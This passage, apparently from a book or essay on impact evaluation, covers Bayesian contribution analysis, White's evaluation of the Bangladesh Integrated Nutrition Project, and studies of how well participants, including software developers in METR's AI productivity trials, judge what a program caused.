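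The last condition matters most, because the false theory of the welding course would have met the other three in the earlier example where motivation explained everything. Contribution analysis is therefore about as good as the evaluator's search for rival explanations. The same is true of the small-n methods that White and Phillips examined. Mayne's procedure also doesn't include a way to decide how confident the evaluator should be at the end. Two evaluators could collect the same documents and interviews and disagree about whether the story is convincing.

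### Putting numbers on the evidence

In *Credible Explanations of Development Outcomes*, a guide for a Swedish government committee on aid, Barbara Befani (2021) proposed using Bayes' rule, a formula for revising a probability in light of new evidence. The evaluator has to supply three numbers: how likely she thought the causal claim was before seeing the evidence, how likely the evidence would be if the claim were true, and how likely it would be if the claim were false.

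Suppose the evaluator of the welding course is 50 percent confident that it helped the trainee at the shipyard get his job. She asks him, and he says it did. Perhaps 90 percent of the trainees the course helped would say so, and 60 percent of those it didn't help would say so anyway, out of gratitude or politeness. Among 200 trainees like him, the course helped 100, and 90 of them say so. Of the 100 it didn't help, 60 say it did. In total, 150 trainees credit the course and 90 of them are right, so her confidence should rise to 60 percent.

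Suppose that instead she finds a note in the shipyard's files, written long before anyone planned an evaluation. The shipyard turned the trainee down in March because he couldn't weld, and hired him in June because he could. Most employers don't write such things down, so she puts the chance of finding a note like this at only 40 percent even if the course was a cause. If it wasn't, she puts the chance at 4 percent. Among the 200 imaginary trainees there would be 44 notes, and 40 of them would belong to people whom the course had helped. Her confidence should rise to 91 percent. In symbols, with C for "the course was a cause" and E for the evidence,

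P(C | E) = P(C) × P(E | C) ÷ [P(C) × P(E | C) + P(not C) × P(E | not C)]

which for the note is 0.5 × 0.4 ÷ (0.5 × 0.4 + 0.5 × 0.04), or 0.91.

The note is less likely to exist than the trainee's thanks but is much better evidence because its likelihood ratio is higher. This ratio is how probable the evidence is if the program was a cause, divided by how probable it is if the program was not. It is 90 ÷ 60, or 1.5, for the thanks and 40 ÷ 4, or 10, for the note.

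| Evidence | If the course was a cause | If it was not | Confidence if found | Confidence if missing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| He credits the course | 90% | 60% | 60% | 20% |
| The note in the files | 40% | 4% | 91% | 38% |

The last column shows the evaluator's confidence in the theory if she looks for the evidence and doesn't find it. A missing note lowers her confidence only somewhat, because such notes are rare anyway. If the trainee says that the course was no help at all, the evaluator's confidence drops to 20 percent. Befani uses the traditional names for these two kinds of evidence. A "smoking gun" greatly strengthens a theory if found, and a "hoop test" badly weakens a theory that fails it.

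Most steps in a program theory are closer to hoop tests, so an evaluator learns more from a missing step than from a completed one.

Befani reports a real case in which evaluators found a smoking gun. A research toolkit had supposedly influenced a city's strategy for coping with shocks. The toolkit was said to have shaped a set of interview questions, the interviews to have fed into a brief with recommendations, and the brief to have influenced the strategy. The evaluators found that about 650 words of the strategy were almost identical to the brief. They put the chance of so much copying at 1 percent if the brief had been an influence, and the chance of the same words appearing by coincidence at one in 100,000. That makes the likelihood ratio 1,000, which raises confidence that the brief influenced the strategy from 50 percent to 99.9 percent.

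The evaluators were less confident in the middle step, that the interview questions had fed into the research. Their main evidence was that someone had last opened the files at about the time the fieldwork began, and this brought their confidence only to 79 percent. They can't be more confident in the whole chain than in its weakest step, so they can be at most 79 percent confident that the toolkit influenced the strategy.

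### Five witnesses or one

An evaluator usually has several pieces of evidence, and if they are independent, she can multiply their likelihood ratios. Suppose that five people, including the trainee, credit the course with the trainee's job, and that each statement has a ratio of 1.5. Together, the statements have a ratio of 1.5⁵, or about 7.6, which raises her confidence that the course led to the job from 50 percent to 88 percent. But if the other four people are repeating what the trainee told them, the five statements count as one, and her confidence should rise only to 60 percent.

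Befani proposes that evaluators weaken any evidence that partly overlaps with other evidence. They do this by moving the probability of seeing the evidence if the causal claim is true closer to the probability of seeing it if the claim is false. In one of her illustrations, two ambiguous observations give 69 percent confidence in the claim if they are independent. Weakening one of them once lowers this to 55 percent, and weakening it twice lowers it to 49 percent. The evaluator has to decide how many times to weaken the evidence, because Bayes' rule doesn't determine this.

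Overlap in evidence can be hard to spot even when it comes from separate sources. Befani describes an evaluation of policies against deforestation in the Brazilian Amazon, where slaughterhouses had agreed not to buy cattle from ranchers who cleared forest. Four pieces of evidence, with approximate likelihood ratios in parentheses, suggested that the agreement had worked: all the major slaughterhouses had signed it (1.2), ranchers said they couldn't go on as before (2), the slaughterhouses had spent more than a million dollars on complying (3.9), and the mood at a municipal meeting had turned against clearing forest within a month (3). Befani treats the four as independent, largely because they came from groups that didn't usually cooperate, and arrives at 97 percent confidence that the agreement had worked.

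People who don't cooperate can still react to the same event. The government was also cracking down on illegal clearing at the time, and Befani is 97 percent confident that the crackdown worked too. Suppose that, if the agreement was not a cause, there was a one-in-five chance that the crackdown alone would have made the last three pieces of evidence as likely as the agreement would have. This assumption is compatible with all her estimates for the separate pieces of evidence, but it lowers confidence that the agreement was a cause from 97 percent to 86, because the crackdown could explain three of the four pieces together.

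### Where the probabilities come from

The note in the shipyard's files raised the evaluator's confidence so much because she put the chance of finding it at 4 percent if the course was not a cause. That figure is her estimate, since nobody has counted how often such notes turn up. If the right figure is 1 percent, her confidence that the course was a cause should rise to 98 percent after finding the note, but if it is 12 percent, her confidence should be only 77 percent.

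Befani says that evaluators can get their probabilities from colleagues, stakeholders or experts, preferably in a structured workshop. She defends the formula partly by citing an experiment on how people use evidence. One bag contains 700 red balls and 300 blue ones, and another contains 300 red and 700 blue. People pick a bag without knowing which it is and draw 12 balls, putting each one back. Those who drew eight red and four blue thought on average that there was a 70 percent chance they had the mostly red bag. Bayes' rule gives the correct answer, 97 percent, so they had underrated their evidence.

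The rule would have corrected them because everybody knew what was in the bags. An evaluator who applies it to a shipyard has to guess how likely her evidence would be if the program had worked and if it hadn't. She may avoid underrating her evidence but can easily overrate it, especially if the charity is paying her. Befani herself warns that when a client hopes a program worked, readers should be suspicious of very low estimates of how likely the evidence would be if it hadn't.

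The evaluator may also be overconfident because she has missed a rival explanation. Suppose she doesn't know that the trainee has an uncle with a repair shop, who may have taught him to weld that spring. If the uncle did, the shipyard's note would be just as likely as if the course had taught him. Say there is a one in four chance that the uncle taught him if the course was not a cause. The chance of finding the note without the course's help then rises from 4 percent to 13 percent, and her confidence should be 75 percent instead of 91 percent. Her arithmetic is correct, so she has no way of noticing the problem until she learns about the uncle.

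The result also depends on the starting figure. Befani suggests 50 percent for an evaluator who wants to let the evidence "speak for itself", but that is a strong assumption about a job training program. If the course did as well as the one in San Diego and kept nobody from finding work, only about six of the 50 trainees who found work did so because of the course. The evaluator should then start at 12 percent for any one of the 50, and the same note would raise her estimate only to 58 percent. The San Diego figure comes from a study with a control group, so she would need a comparison from someone else's study to choose a sensible starting figure for her single case.

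Even so, writing the numbers down is an improvement on an ordinary case study. A critic who thinks 4 percent is far too low can put in 12 and see what changes. It is much harder to argue with an evaluator who merely finds the evidence "compelling". But the final percentage only summarizes the judgments behind it, and readers shouldn't treat it as a measurement.

### How much the program added

An evaluator can be 91 percent sure that a course was a cause without knowing how much of the effect it produced. The evaluators of the city strategy could be almost certain that the brief had influenced it, but they would have been just as certain if the city had pasted in the 650 words and then ignored them.

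The deforestation study has the same limitation. Befani estimates an 86 percent chance that the cattle agreement, the crackdown and a restriction on credit all worked. The claim about the agreement is that it "substantially" reduced clearing, but none of the four pieces of evidence for this claim measures how much forest the agreement saved. A government that could afford only one of the three policies could not tell from the study which to keep. Befani doesn't claim to measure the size of each effect, since her method is meant to explain outcomes.

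An evaluator could try to estimate the size of the effect by adding up single cases. She could investigate all 50 trainees with jobs and count those who got them because of the course, much as Mohr would count the drivers who slowed down for fear of a ticket. This would give her a rough number of successes, but it would miss the trainees who lost an opening because they were in class that day. They are among the 50 without jobs, and a job that somebody didn't get leaves little evidence. An evaluator who works backward from good outcomes will tend to overlook the harm a program did.

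### When elimination works

Elimination works best when an outcome has few possible causes and each leaves clear traces. A booster rocket can fail in only a limited number of ways, and engineers know what traces a failed seal leaves. Copying is almost the only explanation for long identical passages in two documents. An evaluator can be nearly certain of the cause in such cases without a randomized trial or any other comparison group.

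Some of a program's effects are easier to trace than others. If a charity gives a farmer a cow, an evaluator can follow the milk to the market and the money back to the household, and a change in the weather would not account for those sales. It is harder to show that the cow made the family better off overall, because without the cow they might have kept goats, or the son who looks after it might have earned more in town.

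Elimination works poorly when an outcome has many ordinary causes that look alike. Most young people who find work do so by looking for it, and a job found that way carries no distinctive evidence of what caused it. If six of 50 people with jobs would not have found work without a course, an evaluator could interview all 50 and still not know which six they were. Scriven accepts that benefits are harder to establish when they are small, slow and not obvious, especially if nobody can see them in any single case. He also accepts that a randomized trial may be the right choice for some programs with such benefits.

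## White's six principles and the Bangladesh nutrition project

An evaluator with a good comparison group can compare the number of jobs in the two groups without knowing which six of the 50 trainees owe their jobs to the course. She can also study the causal chain to find out why the difference is so small. In 2009 White, who headed a funder of impact evaluations, recommended combining the two methods and set out six principles for doing so. Evaluators should map the causal chain, understand the context, expect effects to differ from person to person, use a credible counterfactual, analyze the facts rigorously, and mix qualitative with quantitative methods.

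To map the causal chain, White starts with the project's documents and then asks managers, field staff and beneficiaries how they think the project works. He suggests asking how an average villager would hear about it and why she would join. Context matters because a program may work only where people lack what it provides. In Ghana, new textbooks and repaired classrooms improved enrollment and learning after years of crisis had left schools with almost no supplies. The same improvements might have had less effect in schools that already worked fairly well.

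Some differences in effect are predictable. For example, extra food should add more weight to a malnourished child than to a well-fed one. White wants evaluators to name the groups they expect to differ before they collect data, so that they can make each group large enough and avoid reporting a difference that arose by chance.

For the counterfactual, White normally requires a comparison group, whether randomized or matched, so he accepts Cook's main objection.

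White uses "factual analysis" to mean checking things like who received the program and whether they learned what it taught. For example, evaluators found that a farm advice service in Kenya had no effect on crop yields. Research stations were supposed to pass new findings to the advisers, who would pass them to farmers. But the findings never reached the advisers, who were recommending practices that most farmers had adopted long before.

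Qualitative work can reveal explanations that nobody thought to put in a survey. When White studied a loan program for women in India, a man complained that his 22-year-old daughter couldn't get a loan because his wife already had one. The evaluators realized that villagers saw a loan as belonging to the household, which explained why fewer women took part in households where more than one was eligible.

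### A project that seemed to work

White's main example is the Bangladesh Integrated Nutrition Project, which began in 1995 and cost about $66 million, most of it from the World Bank. Close to 70 percent of the country's children under five were malnourished. The project's designers blamed harmful habits at least as much as poverty, partly because malnutrition was common even in the richest fifth of households. For example, many women ate less during pregnancy, hoping that a smaller baby would be easier to deliver.

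In each community the project hired local mothers with at least eight years of schooling. Every month they weighed the children under two, plotted the weights on growth charts and picked out children who were severely malnourished or growing too slowly. These children were supposed to get extra food for three months. Malnourished pregnant women were supposed to get extra food too. But the designers expected most of the benefit to come from advising mothers, who would learn better habits, adopt them and have healthier children.

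At first the project looked like a success. More than 90 percent of the children came to at least some of the weighing sessions, and the project's monitoring system showed large falls in severe malnutrition. According to White's World Bank report, *Project Performance Assessment Report Bangladesh Integrated Nutrition Project* (2005), the Bank decided to extend the approach nationwide before it had even the midterm evaluation results.

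Anyone who studied only the project areas would also have had good news to report at the end. The project's own evaluators found that severe malnutrition fell by 61 percent between 1996 and 2003, well past the 40 percent target, although moderate malnutrition rose.

### What the comparisons found

Children elsewhere in Bangladesh were also getting heavier. Evaluators score a child's weight by how many standard deviations it is above or below the median for a reference group of the same age. In the project's own surveys, the average score in project areas rose from −2.30 to −1.87, a gain of 0.43. In the comparison areas it rose from −2.24 to −1.94, a gain of 0.30. That leaves a gain of 0.13 for the project, less than a third of the apparent gain. Even that difference could be due to chance, because the first survey covered only 161 comparison children.

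The charity Save the Children compared three project subdistricts with three others in 2002. Severe malnutrition affected 11 percent of children in the project areas and 12 percent in the others.

White and his colleagues then built a better comparison group for the World Bank's *Maintaining Momentum to 2015?*, an evaluation published in 2005. They matched children from a national nutrition survey with children in the project areas on age, sex, mother's height and schooling, land, housing and other traits. Because children's weights in Bangladesh vary with the seasons, they used only surveys from the same time of year. They estimated that the project had raised the average weight score by 0.13 or 0.14 at the midterm but by only 0.01 or 0.02 at the end, and concluded that it had reduced malnutrition by at most 5 percent.

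White's 2009 summary that there was "no project impact" overall is therefore a little too strong. The effect was small but statistically significant at the midterm and had almost vanished by the end. In *Assessing interventions to improve child nutrition*, White and Masset (2007) wrote more cautiously that the effect on body measurements "has not been large".

The evaluators attribute most of the national improvement to cheaper and more plentiful food. Rice harvests grew rapidly in the late 1990s, and incomes rose. The real price of rice fell by 14 percent between the early and late 1990s, and by another 15 percent from 1999 to 2002.

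The most malnourished children seem to have gained more from the project, but the evidence for this is weaker. At midterm, 1.6 percent of project children were more than four standard deviations below the median weight, compared with 3.2 percent of children in the comparison group. By the end, the figures were 1.4 and 1.7 percent. Most of the other evidence comes from registers of children who received extra food, which show that the most malnourished gained the most. The evaluators couldn't build a proper comparison group for these children, and some would probably have recovered anyway, because staff had picked them when their weight was unusually low.

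Matching doesn't rule out selection bias in the main result either. Planners had chosen subdistricts with high immunization rates and avoided the most disaster-prone ones. Just before the project reached the villages, children in the chosen areas were already taller and heavier for their age than children elsewhere. That difference would normally make a project look more effective than it was, so it can't easily explain this project's weak results. But a charity was running its own nutrition program in one of the comparison subdistricts, which could have hidden part of a real effect.

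Two supporters of the project, Levinson and Rohde (2005), called the data in a critical article by Hossain and others in *Health Policy and Planning* "flawed" and its portrayal of the project "biased and unfortunate". They were not responding to White's matched comparison. *The Bangladesh Integrated Nutrition Project* (2005), another World Bank study, was an attempt to settle the debate. White reports that the Bank's nutrition team kept presenting the project as a success, and that the national program modeled on it had problems and closed early. He is not a neutral source, because he led the evaluation whose advice the team ignored.

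### Where the causal chain broke

To find out why the project had achieved so little, the evaluators checked each link in the chain. About 70 percent of the children who qualified for extra food weren't getting it. One reason was that staff had trouble reading the growth charts. The evaluators showed four sample charts to ten of the women who weighed the children, and none recognized the one that showed normal growth.

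The rules for admitting children were also faulty. Any child whose growth had slowed qualified, and since this often happens to healthy children, over 40 percent of those in the feeding program were not malnourished. About a third of the pregnant women who received extra food shared it.

Mothers learned from the advice but often didn't follow it. In project areas, 94 percent of women knew they should avoid hard work during pregnancy, and 53 percent avoided it. In comparison areas, the figures were 83 and 44 percent. The project seems to have improved both knowledge and behavior, but the gap between them was about 40 percentage points in both places. The main reasons for the gap were lack of money and lack of time. Poor women found it harder to eat more, and women with children to mind or fields to work found it harder to rest.

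Many women also weren't free to follow the advice, which the project had aimed almost entirely at mothers. According to the World Bank evaluation, only one in five women made decisions about her own and her children's health by herself. Among women who lived with their mothers-in-law, only one in ten did. Men did the shopping. Women in one focus group said they might follow the advice once their mothers-in-law had died.

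One link in the causal chain was weak even when women followed the project's advice. The project added little more than a kilogram to a woman's weight gain over six months of pregnancy, which other research suggests would make her baby only about 20 grams heavier. A direct estimate was about 80 grams, and higher for malnourished mothers. But a woman's weight before pregnancy matters more than the weight she gains during it, and the project did little to improve pre-pregnancy weight.

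### Which findings needed a comparison

Much of what the evaluators learned came from the project areas alone, but the conclusions about what the project had changed did not.

| Finding | How the evaluators knew | Comparison needed? |
|---|---|---|
| Over 90 percent of children came to weighing sessions | Survey in project areas | No |
| About 70 percent of eligible children weren't getting extra food | Registers and field data | No |
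| Staff misread growth charts | Test of ten workers | No |
| About a third of women shared their food | Interviews | No |
| The project improved mothers' knowledge | Surveys inside and outside the project areas | Yes |
| Most of the improvement in nutrition would have happened anyway | Comparison areas and matched children | Yes |
| The most malnourished children gained more | Matched children and feeding registers | Yes, but the evaluators had only a partial one |

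Findings of the first kind can set an upper limit on a program's effect. If 70 percent of eligible children weren't getting extra food, the feeding could directly help only about 30 percent of them. But an evaluator couldn't have told from this alone whether the project caused a tenth of the fall in severe malnutrition or half of it.

The size of the effect mattered for deciding what to do next. The World Bank evaluators used it to estimate that, by its end, the project was spending about $4,100 for each child's life it saved. They calculated that giving families rice would have cost about $2,200 per life, although this figure comes from a simulation.

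Some questions that look purely factual also depend on what would have happened without the project. White gives the example of a grant to schools. An evaluator can trace every dollar to textbooks, but the school might have bought the same textbooks anyway, in which case the grant freed its own money for something else. The extra food in Bangladesh raises the same problem. Many women who kept it for themselves said they ate no more than usual, so it had apparently replaced part of their normal meals.

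Survey results can vary with who conducts the survey, even on simple facts. In Save the Children's survey, 4 percent of mothers in project areas who were asked about exclusive breastfeeding practiced it. In the project's own survey, 63 percent followed the breastfeeding advice. The two surveys may have measured different things, but an evaluator who saw only one would have judged how badly this link was broken very differently depending on which one it was.

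### Testing a theory of harm

A comparison group is of limited use if evaluators don't think to measure the harm a program might do. White's example is social funds, which give development money to communities for local projects. Their managers believed the funds also improved government, because officials learned by watching them and taking part. Critics said the funds weakened government by bypassing its procedures, taking staff away from ministries and disrupting their spending plans. White calls the critics' account the "anti-theory", and the evaluators tested it alongside the official one.

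This goes further than Weiss's example of teachers who visit pupils' homes, which follows several chains that all lead to a benefit. An evaluator with an anti-theory has a reason to ask how many people left the ministries to work for the fund, a question the fund's managers might not suggest.

As with the home visits, though, both theories assume that the program changed something, so testing one against the other doesn't replace a comparison group. White notes that selection bias is a risk here too, because communities with strong local ties are more likely to apply for money meant to strengthen those ties.

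### Letting the data change the theory

White tells evaluators to revise the program theory when the data surprise them. This is in tension with his advice to name groups in advance, and with Cook's worry that an evaluator can always find a theory to fit the results.

Some revisions to the theory are harmless because they reflect changes in the program itself. Social funds at first assumed that the ministries on their approval committees would pay to run and maintain whatever the funds built. When this didn't work, some funds began asking for the ministry's agreement on each project, and others set money aside for maintenance. An evaluator who kept testing the original theory would have been testing an assumption that these funds no longer relied on.

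Revising a theory because of the results themselves is riskier. White distinguishes between a data miner, who digs until he finds what he is looking for, and an analyst, who lets expected and unexpected patterns emerge. But an open-minded analyst will find chance patterns too. If a program has no effect in any of 20 separate groups and she tests each at the usual 5 percent level, there is a 64 percent chance (1 − 0.95²⁰) that at least one will appear to show an effect.

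She can protect herself by taking an idea from one source and testing it on another. White learned about the power of mothers-in-law from anthropologists' accounts of Bangladesh, then used the household surveys to identify women who lived with theirs. The surveys supported the idea only in part. Living with a mother-in-law reduced participation mainly in the two more conservative of the six subdistricts. In the Save the Children data, it clearly widened the gap between knowledge and behavior for only one of three practices, breastfeeding. Without an outside source, an evaluator can look for patterns in half of her data and test them in the other half. A given chance pattern should pass that test no more than about one time in 20.

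White's other suggestion about mothers-in-law is harder to defend. He says the project may at first have caused conflict between them and the younger women, and that a later evaluation might find a benefit. That may be true, but he offered it after the results were in and gave no date by which the benefit should appear, and Cook complained about saving a theory in exactly this way.

The evaluators also proposed the rice explanation after seeing that nutrition had improved by more than wealth, education and the other factors in their analysis could explain. But their main conclusion doesn't depend on it. Children in the comparison areas gained weight too, which would count against the project whether the cause was rice, wages or something else.

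### When there is nobody to compare

Even in Bangladesh, a comparison couldn't answer every question. The project tried counseling couples in one of the six subdistricts its evaluators surveyed, and counseled only women in the other five. Including husbands might have helped, but nobody could separate its effect from the effects of other differences between that subdistrict and the rest. The survey covered thousands of children, but only one subdistrict received couples counseling. White and Phillips use this as an example of a small-n problem inside a large project.

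They also accept a small-n evaluation when money or politics rules out a comparison group, but they don't accept a program's complexity alone as a reason. A comparison group can show whether a complicated program had an overall effect, even if nobody can trace how it came about. For example, World Bank researchers found that electricity reduced birth rates in rural areas. According to White, the researchers found evidence that television had helped by spreading knowledge of contraception, but they couldn't separate all the other possible causes, such as higher incomes.

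White and Phillips combine the methods of Scriven, Mayne and others into one procedure for cases where no comparison is possible. As in contribution analysis, the evaluator starts from the program theory and its assumptions. She plans which documents to collect and whom to interview. She also sets out the rival explanations in as much detail as the program theory, and notes what she would expect to find if each one were true and if it were false. She then checks them all against the evidence, returning to earlier steps when she learns something unexpected. A careful chronology helps, because a program can't have caused a change that came before it, unless people were reacting to news that it was coming.

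Oxfam used one of these methods to evaluate its campaign for better health care in Africa. One of the campaign's aims was to get civil society organizations to work together more. The evaluation examined whether any improvement was due to Oxfam, to other groups or to both. It found that the campaign had helped, but that in Malawi Oxfam had built on the success of an earlier campaign about medicine supplies, which had already brought organizations together.

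White and Phillips define proof "beyond reasonable doubt" as enough evidence to convince a reasonable and independent person. But they also describe the goal as assessing the "plausibility" of causal claims, as if this much lower standard were the same. When the monitoring data came in from Bangladesh, it was plausible that the nutrition project had caused most of the improvement, but the comparisons later showed that it probably hadn't.

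Without comparison data in Bangladesh, an evaluator following these steps would have found the unfed children and the misread charts, which would have made her doubt the official theory. She might also have thought of the price of rice, but then she would have had evidence for two possible causes: mothers had learned better habits, and families could afford more food. She would have had to judge how much each had contributed, relying partly on interviews with people who, as White and Phillips warn, tend to give a program too much credit.

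The 2012 framework doesn't replace the 2009 principles. White and Phillips still prefer a large comparison where one is possible, and White had used case studies long before. In the 1990s he studied the effects of aid on whole economies by working out what the national accounts might have looked like without aid. In 2009 he wrote that the counterfactual is "most usually" defined by a control group, which allowed for exceptions.

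White had become willing to conclude more without a control group. White and Phillips say that a good small-n evaluation can also assess how far a program was responsible for an outcome, on a scale from no discernible impact to high impact. They treat the rival explanations as counterfactuals because each describes another way the outcome could have come about. But an evaluator who knows that cheaper rice could have improved children's nutrition still doesn't know how much of the improvement it caused. In 2009 White had used a comparison group to answer that question.

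White and Phillips's case is strongest when a comparison is impossible in principle, as with a change in one country's tariffs. It is weaker when evaluators lack the money or permission for a comparison group, though White and Phillips advise them to look for more money first. A tight budget may justify accepting weaker evidence, but evaluators should then make more limited claims.

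## How well participants and evaluators judge what a program caused

An evaluator who has no comparison group relies on people's judgment about causes. She asks participants what the program did for them, then decides how far to believe them and which rival explanations deserve attention. If the program has also had a randomized trial, researchers can check these judgments against the trial's results, but few have. Smith, Whalley and Wilcox (2021) report in *Are Participants Good Evaluators?* that after looking for more than a decade, they knew of only three earlier studies that tested participants' ratings, two of which their own talks had inspired.

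### Trainees' ratings of a job program

Smith, Whalley and Wilcox (2012) started with the training that the US government offered under the Job Training Partnership Act. In the late 1980s and early 1990s, an experiment at 16 sites admitted some applicants at random and kept others out. A later survey asked trainees whether the program had helped them get a job or do better at one. The economists' slides, *Are Program Participants Good Evaluators?*, compare the answers with the experiment's estimates of how much the program had changed people's earnings over 18 months.

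| Group | Said the program helped | Estimated effect on earnings | Approximate 95 percent range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adult women | 65% | +$751 | +$288 to +$1,214 |
| Adult men | 63% | +$538 | −$205 to +$1,281 |
| Young women | 72% | −$45 | −$623 to +$534 |
| Young men | 67% | −$777 | −$1,685 to +$131 |

The young trainees gave the program the best ratings but seem to have gained the least from it. However, four groups are too few to establish a pattern, and the ratings look more accurate if success means holding any job during the 18 months.

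Smith and colleagues therefore used the experiment to predict how much each trainee had gained, given his or her background, and compared the predicted gains of trainees who said the program had helped with those of trainees who said it hadn't. They did this for eight measures of work and pay in each of the four groups, using two sets of background traits, for a total of 64 comparisons. Trainees who said the program had helped had larger predicted gains in 25 comparisons and smaller ones in 35. Only five of the 64 differences were statistically significant, when about three would be expected by chance, and in three of those five, the trainees who said the program had helped had smaller predicted gains.

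A second method produced mixed results. It assumes that the program didn't change anyone's place in the earnings ranking, so a woman who out-earned 75 percent of the trainees would, without training, have out-earned 75 percent of the untrained. Under that assumption, adult women's ratings rose with their gains. Young men's ratings fell as their gains rose, young women's appeared to do the same, and adult men's showed no pattern. The assumption is strong, and Smith and colleagues conclude that the ratings and the effects are unrelated overall.

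Trainees were, however, more likely to credit the program if they had jobs or earned more, and in many cases if their earnings had risen since they applied. Their ratings also varied with the kind of training, as if they judged how much good the program did by how much help they received. Smith and colleagues call this acting as a "lay scientist", in which people use something easy to observe because it is hard to work out what would have happened without the program. In the welding example, trainees with jobs would say that the course worked and those still looking would say that it didn't, so half of the 100 trainees would recommend the course even if it had no effect.

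The trainees may still have been right. Some may have been thinking of a more pleasant job, or of pay they expected to earn after the survey ended. Predictions from background traits are also a crude guide to what the program did for one person, so they could miss some real insight. But in either case, an evaluator can't use the ratings to learn about earnings.

The same economists found no consistent relationship in a second experiment, which gave supported jobs to former prisoners, recovering addicts, high school dropouts and long-term welfare recipients. They found a modest positive relationship, mostly among older participants, in a third experiment, which tested a Connecticut welfare reform that put a time limit on benefits. The Connecticut survey asked people whether they had gone to work sooner than they would have without the time limit. Smith and colleagues suspect this wording helped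 because it focused people on one specific outcome and on what would have happened otherwise. They can't be sure, since the program and its participants also differed from those in the other two experiments.

### Asking directly about the counterfactual

If vague questions are the problem, better questions might solve it. Smith and colleagues suggest asking trainees for the percent chance that they would have a job today if they hadn't taken part. An evaluator could then estimate the program's effect without a comparison group by subtracting the average answer from the percentage of trainees who have jobs.

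In *Can business owners form accurate counterfactuals?*, World Bank economist David McKenzie (2016) tried questions of this kind on people who had entered a Nigerian business plan competition. According to a World Bank blog post, almost 24,000 people applied in the first year, 6,000 of them got four days of training, and 1,200 won awards averaging $50,000. A lottery chose 729 of the winners, so McKenzie already had an experimental estimate of what the money did. He asked winners how they would have fared if they had lost, and losers how they would have fared if they had won, including the percent chance that they would be running a firm and how many employees they would have.

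The losers estimated fairly accurately how much winning would have raised their chance of running a business, though McKenzie warns that they may have had little room to overestimate, because the true effect was close to the largest possible. They greatly overestimated how much the award would have helped their firms grow. The winners overestimated both effects. According to *Business Owners* (2016), a blog post that quotes the paper at length, losers thought they would have grown more with the award than the winners did, and winners thought they would have grown less without it than the losers did.

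If an evaluator corrected for this by shrinking everyone's estimate uniformly, she would still rank the groups of owners wrongly, because their answers didn't show which groups had gained the most.

INCLUDE, a research platform on African development, points out a weakness in McKenzie's benchmark: the experiment used self-reported results, and winners had a reason to exaggerate because they received the money in four installments that depended on hitting targets. If they did exaggerate, the losers' expectations were even further from the truth than they appear. The winners' error would not change, because it concerns how firms grew without the award, and the losers who reported that growth had no installments to protect.

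The winners' mistake is what one would expect from people who forget that they would have made some progress anyway. *Retrospective Pretest and Counterfactual Self-Report*, a study of graduate students at a large North American university, found signs that students forget this too. It randomly assigned them one of two versions of a survey about their confidence in their research skills. One version asked how confident they had been before their program, and the other asked how confident they would be now if they had never enrolled. The two groups' answers were virtually identical.

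Treating a participant's old situation as the counterfactual would be correct for graduate school if nobody's research skills ever improved outside it. For job training it would be badly wrong. Suppose none of the 100 welding trainees had a job when the course began. If they all treat their old situation as the counterfactual, they will credit the course with all 50 jobs they found, even though the untrained group also found 50.

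Participants can even misremember where they started. Smith and colleagues cite a 1984 experiment by Conway and Ross on a study-skills course that didn't work. Afterwards, students who had taken the course rated their skills no higher than students who hadn't, but they believed they had improved because they remembered their old skills as worse than they had said at the time.

Participants sometimes judge a program's effects accurately. In a randomized trial of cash grants and business support for young women in Kenya, Jakiela and her coauthors found that participants held "remarkably accurate beliefs" about how the help had affected the kind of work people did. Whether somebody runs a business is easy to see, and a gift of money or equipment can change it directly. The losers in Nigeria also did best on the question of whether somebody runs a business. Perhaps people judge a large effect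 on a visible, yes-or-no outcome better than they judge growth, but the Nigerian winners got even this simple question wrong.

### Programmers who misjudged their own speed

The trainees and business owners had experienced only one of the two conditions they were comparing, but software developers in a trial by METR, a research organization that measures what AI systems can do, had experienced both many times.

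For *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (2025), Becker, Rush and colleagues recruited 16 developers to work on software projects they knew well. The developers listed 246 real tasks, about 15 each, which took two hours on average. A simulated coin flip then determined whether they could use AI tools on each task. Before the coin flip, the developers expected AI to cut task time by 24 percent. After the study, they estimated that it had cut it by 20 percent. But tasks took 19 percent longer when they could use AI.

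Experience moved the developers' estimate only four percentage points toward the measured result, which was 43 points from their original estimate. The true effect is uncertain, but their revised estimate is far outside the 95 percent confidence interval, which runs from tasks taking 2 percent longer with AI to 39 percent longer. Experts who forecast the result did worse than the developers. Economists predicted that AI would shorten the tasks by 39 percent, and machine learning researchers predicted 38 percent.

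After each task, the developers themselves reported how long they had spent on it, so they could supply accurate enough facts and still draw the wrong conclusion from them. A developer who did seven or eight tasks each way, some easy and some hard, would struggle to notice a 19 percent difference. That difficulty alone would have led some to guess too high and others too low, and the errors would mostly have canceled out. Instead, their final estimate was close to what they had expected at the start.

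The trial doesn't show how AI affects programmers today. In a follow-up with newer tools, METR (2026) collected data from 57 developers on more than 800 tasks. With AI, ten of the original developers finished tasks an estimated 18 percent faster and 47 new ones finished 4 percent faster, though both intervals include zero. METR considers these figures too low, because 30 to 50 percent of the developers said they were holding back tasks they didn't want to do without AI. Later in the year, METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) avoided this problem by giving everyone the same task. People using a newer model needed about 4.4 hours to match what people using an older one achieved in eight hours.

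In *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment*, the blogger TFD (2026) used the follow-up data to estimate a speedup of 12 percent on the tasks that developers had expected AI to shorten the most, compared with 6 percent overall. The developers may have known something about where AI would help, even though they couldn't say how much. METR still calls self-reported speedups "quite unreliable", but hopes that carefully chosen questions could be useful when combined with studies of how people spend their time.

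### What evaluators bring to the evidence

Even skilled evaluators may misjudge what a program caused. In *Can we do small n impact evaluations?*, White turns to the psychology of causal judgment to find out what would count as credible evidence in a single case, and he writes that people are not very good at judging causes.

White puts most weight on the "fundamental attribution error", the tendency to explain events by what people did rather than by their circumstances. In a classic experiment, Jones and Harris (1967), in *The Attribution of Attitudes*, had students read essays for or against Fidel Castro. The students took an essay as a sign of the writer's real opinion even when they knew the writer had not chosen which side to argue. White infers that evaluators will overstate what a program did and overlook wider social trends. This inference is a bit of a stretch, because a training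 course is one of a welding trainee's circumstances, so the same error could lead an evaluator to credit the trainee's determination and underrate the course.

Confirmation bias is a clearer threat. In *On the Failure to Eliminate Hypotheses in a Conceptual Task*, Peter Wason (1960) told students that the numbers 2, 4, 6 fit a rule, and asked them to discover it by proposing other sets of three. Many guessed something like "numbers that go up by two", tried 8, 10, 12, heard that it fit, and became more confident. The rule was any three numbers in increasing order. Only six of the 29 students found it without first announcing a wrong rule. To find their mistake, students had to try a set that didn't fit their guess, such as 1, 2, 10.

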